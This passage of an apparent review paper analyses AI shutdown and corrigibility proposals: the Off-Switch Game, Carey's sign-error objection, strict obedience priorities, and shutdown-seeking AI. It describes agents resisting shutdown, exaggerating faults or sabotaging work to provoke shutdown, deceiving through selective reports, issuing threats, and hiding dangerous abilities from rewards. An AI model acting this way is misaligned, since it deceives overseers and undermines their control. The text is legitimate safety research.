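Thorstad rewrites Thornley's requirements so that an agent may encourage people to shut it down. The new requirements cover shutdown requests in general instead of a button, and they apply only in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may suit different settings. In those circumstances, the agent must shut down when asked and must not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad omits Thornley's requirement that the agent not try to cause the button to be pressed. Thorstad is concerned with circumstances in which the agent's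 actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and it would be strange to forbid the agent from encouraging people to stop it then.

That is a good reason to allow asking, but the remaining requirements also allow exaggeration and sabotage. They allow exaggeration because exaggerating a fault does not prevent a shutdown request. They allow sabotage because an agent that creates a danger also creates the circumstances in which it may encourage people to stop it. If the agent gains from shutdown, sabotage even counts as pursuing its goals competently. Thorstad does not defend either behaviour. The original definition of corrigibility also forbids an agent to manipulate or deceive its programmers, but Thorstad sets that part aside as beyond the scope of the paper.

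Anyone who drops the ban on causing shutdown therefore has to keep the ban on deception, which rules out the exaggerated 30%. The ban must also cover selective reports, because an agent that runs 100 tests and mentions only the five failures misleads people without saying anything false. Even then, an agent could break something and openly say so. Preventing this requires a narrower no-inducement condition, under which the agent may make shutdown more likely by telling the truth but must not gain by causing the fault it reports.

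Carey and Everitt require the agent to keep the human vigilant, which gives a standard for how much it should tell people. They point out that people who know more about what the agent will do can be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. But vigilance allows needless requests, so an agent that exaggerates could still meet this standard unless developers also counted needless shutdowns as errors. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant if it did enough good elsewhere to make up for the harm.

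### Accepting shutdown for the information it carries

An agent that shared the developers' payoffs would need none of these rules. In the table, it would gain 50 by asking and lose 50 by exaggerating or creating the risk. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent of this type, a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or describe the plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

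Suppose there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth 100 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −400. The human knows which, and the robot does not.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (90%) | If the plan is bad (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Waiting is worth 40 more than acting, because the human stops the plan only when it would do harm. The robot accepts shutdown because a press shows that the plan was bad, not because it is rewarded for accepting. It also has no reason to provoke a press. If it exaggerated the plan's dangers until the human was sure to stop it, or spoiled the plan so that the human was right to stop it, it would get 0 instead of 90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot that thinks the plan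 could be either good or bad does best by waiting.

This works only because the press carries information. If the switch went off at random, as if lightning had struck it, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. Real people make mistakes, so they fall somewhere in between. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

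$$90(1-e) - 40e = 90 - 130e$$

and the robot does better to act immediately once $e$ is above about 31%. If the plan had a 30% chance of being bad, acting would be worth −50. A robot whose human chose wrongly more than about 37% of the time would then switch itself off without asking. Here an agent causes its own shutdown for the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

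A robot that is certain what the human wants learns nothing when the human presses its off switch, so even a small chance of human error would stop it from deferring. Making the robot doubt everything would not solve this, because it could not then choose a good plan to propose. The model also assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

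*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI that knows things the human does not sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human reasons perfectly. For instance, the AI might have checked that a plan is safe, while the human cannot see the check and would stop the plan. Letting the two communicate never lowers the payoff they share. But the AI may defer less often when they can exchange a limited amount of information than when they cannot communicate at all.

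### When the agent's model of people is wrong

Carey objects that the robot defers only if its designers have correctly described what people might want. A shutdown button is there for when the designers have made a mistake.

In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and the human knows which. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into 54. Whatever it learns about the human, such a system expects at least 2 from the action and 0 from shutting down. It can only interpret an order to stop as a human mistake, so it carries on. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and can't gain more than 2 in any game.

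Programming the system to obey every shutdown order, regardless of its own calculations, solves the problem in this version. The human can then tell the system to take a safe action worth 1. A sound system does so, and the human switches off a faulty one, so the average value is 0.9. But if a faulty system can avoid reaching the point where the human can give the order, its sign error leads it to do so. A large reward for shutting down removes this resistance, but as described earlier, it also leads sound systems to press their own shutdown button.

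Carey argues that obedience should depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of on the agent's whole model being correct. Asking for correction can also depend on that model, which limits how much developers can expect from an agent that asks. A system with the sign error would never ask, because its own calculations would show nothing wrong.

### Treating blocking and causing alike

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human also tells the agent whether to shut down. The agent can follow this order, block a shutdown, cause one, or refer the decision back to the human. It must never block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one after an order to stay on. The order should not change how the agent ranks its tasks.

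An agent with a fixed preference about shutdown would block or cause some shutdowns, as in Thornley's First Theorem. Benavoli and colleagues show that the preference therefore has to depend on the order. One way to do this is to add a bonus to the agent's score whenever it is on after an order to stay on, or off after an order to shut down. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If it can gain up to 10 per task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but a job with 100 tasks needs a bonus above 1,000. No finite bonus covers jobs of every length, so Benavoli and colleagues give obedience strict priority. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers its tasks only to break a tie.

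An agent could also learn a fixed preference by accident. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 choices that people made, 700 of them in emergencies where the person wanted the agent off. If the data do not include each person's instructions, the agent learns that people generally want it off. It may then shut itself down when somebody has told it to keep working.

This scheme allows an agent to ask for shutdown, because it can always refer the decision back to the human. But Benavoli and colleagues treat the human's order as given, so they do not cover an agent that influences the order. An agent that exaggerates a fault until the human orders a shutdown, and then shuts down, has fully obeyed. The priority on obedience gives the agent no reason to do this or to refrain, since it can obey either order equally well. Its incentive to influence the order therefore depends on its tasks. If shutdown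 would interrupt a valuable task, the agent has a reason to talk the human out of ordering it.

Strict priorities can also have odd results under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that an absolute rule against killing might forbid an agent to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think an order to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty. But an agent with a strict priority would still abandon all its work if doing so made it slightly more certain of receiving the order.

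### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson go much further and propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers can define shutdown and reward it in training.
2. An AI that has shut down does nothing more. By contrast, an AI that has made 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain of the number, so it may go on making and counting them indefinitely.
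3. Developers can put obstacles between the AI and its shutdown, so that doing useful work is the easiest way past them.
4. They can arrange these obstacles so that an AI with a dangerous ability could use it to shut down immediately.

If all four premises hold, a weak AI will do its work so that it is allowed to stop, and an AI that becomes dangerous will switch itself off. But the second premise covers only what happens after shutdown, so an AI that is still trying to reach its off switch has as much reason as any other AI to take extreme measures.

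Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work a fallback for when it cannot reach its off switch. Developers could combine this with other safety measures. Conitzer also lists assumptions under which the plan would guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level must be enough to reach the off switch. Developers must finish testing an AI whose ability lies between those two levels before they build anything stronger, and that AI must switch itself off immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer describes these assumptions as rather strong and uses them mainly to show how difficult it is to make the plan foolproof.

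### Misbehaving until somebody presses the button

An AI that cannot reach its off switch can try to make people press it, as the picture-making agent did. A reader of an online draft of the paper by Goldstein and Robinson argued that this is most likely on ambitious projects, because failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding. The reader also pointed out that people can't use their usual answer to threats, switching the AI off, when shutdown is what the AI wants. That answer does work against an AI that threatens to do damage unless it gets money for a factory, because shutdown stops it from getting what it wants.

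Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can make useful work an easier way for the AI to get shut down than misbehaving. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the AI now, and its value falls by 1% for each day the AI has to wait. Misbehaving has a 90% chance of leading to a shutdown ten days later, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. The developers promise to switch the AI off when it finishes its job. If it trusts them completely, it will work on any job that takes up to 20 days. On a longer job, it does better by misbehaving.

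Another of their suggestions, a slow shutdown, would extend this limit. Developers would cut a misbehaving AI's computing power so far that it could no longer manipulate anyone, but leave it running for a while before switching it off. In the example, each day of delay adds a day to the longest job the AI will do, so a delay of 100 days would allow jobs of up to 120 days.

Both replies depend on the AI's trust in the promise. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that the developers will keep their word, even a job that takes no time is worth 0.8, less than the 0.81 from misbehaving. With the 100-day delay, this AI would still do jobs of up to 98 days. But an AI that did not mind waiting would compare 80% with 90%, and would misbehave however long the delay was. An AI might have good reason to doubt the promise, because the more useful it is, the more the developers lose by switching it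 off. They might also restart it for the next job, which would make the promise worthless to an AI that wanted to stay off.

As a further deterrent, the online draft suggested that developers create two kinds of shutdown, one that the AI seeks and one that it wants to avoid, and threaten a manipulative AI with the second. This brings back the original shutdown problem, because an AI that has just misbehaved would expect the unwanted kind and have a reason to resist it.

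Goldstein and Robinson's remaining reply is that developers can try again, because a failure ends with the AI off. This is not very reassuring if greater damage makes people press the button sooner, since some damage leaves nothing to try again with. Another reader of the draft proposed that people should give in immediately to any plausible threat. The AI would then have no need to carry out its threats, but it would do little useful work, because making a threat would be quicker than doing almost any job. Goldstein and Robinson recognise that the AI might be either unsafe or not useful, but they think good design can avoid this dilemma.

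Trying again also conflicts with the last of Conitzer's assumptions, that developers stop building stronger AIs once one has switched itself off. Conitzer worries that they would instead keep making the off switch harder to reach, to get more work out of the AI. Eventually they might build one with an unanticipated dangerous ability that gave it no quick way to shut down.

### Harmful routes to shutdown and human dependence

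An AI that wants to be shut down may not care how it happens. Conitzer mentions the extreme case in which it destroys the world along with itself. In less extreme cases, it might first create other powerful AIs to make sure that its shutdown had worked, or delay shutting down while it made major changes to the world to improve its chances of success. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy every one of them. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on the world, but concedes that developers may be unable to specify this precisely.

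Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that simply tried to shut down would usually be more likely to succeed than one that first tried to overpower people, who might notice and interfere. They add that people who did notice could let the AI shut down. This argument is persuasive when an easy shutdown is available, but their plan gets useful work out of the AI by withholding an easy shutdown until the work is done.

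Conitzer also describes an AI that shuts down too late. For years it fails to reach its off switch and does excellent work, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way to switch itself off. Going back to an older AI may not help if a widely publicised discovery made the shutdown possible, because the older AI could use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends obstacles that an AI will overcome either immediately or never. Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutting an agent down must do no harm would also prevent such dependence, but would make the AI less useful.

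An AI with the goal of shutting down may still resist other corrections. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might oppose the removal of that goal, since it would then be less likely to shut down.

A footnote in Goldstein and Robinson's online draft describes a goal that avoids many of these problems: the AI should either lack a given dangerous ability or be off. An AI without the ability already meets this goal, so it gains nothing by provoking a shutdown, although it would need another goal to give it a reason to work. If it acquires the ability, it can meet the goal only by shutting down. They note that a reward function for this goal would be hard to design. Developers can reward only what they observe, so an AI that had the ability could earn the same reward by hiding it.
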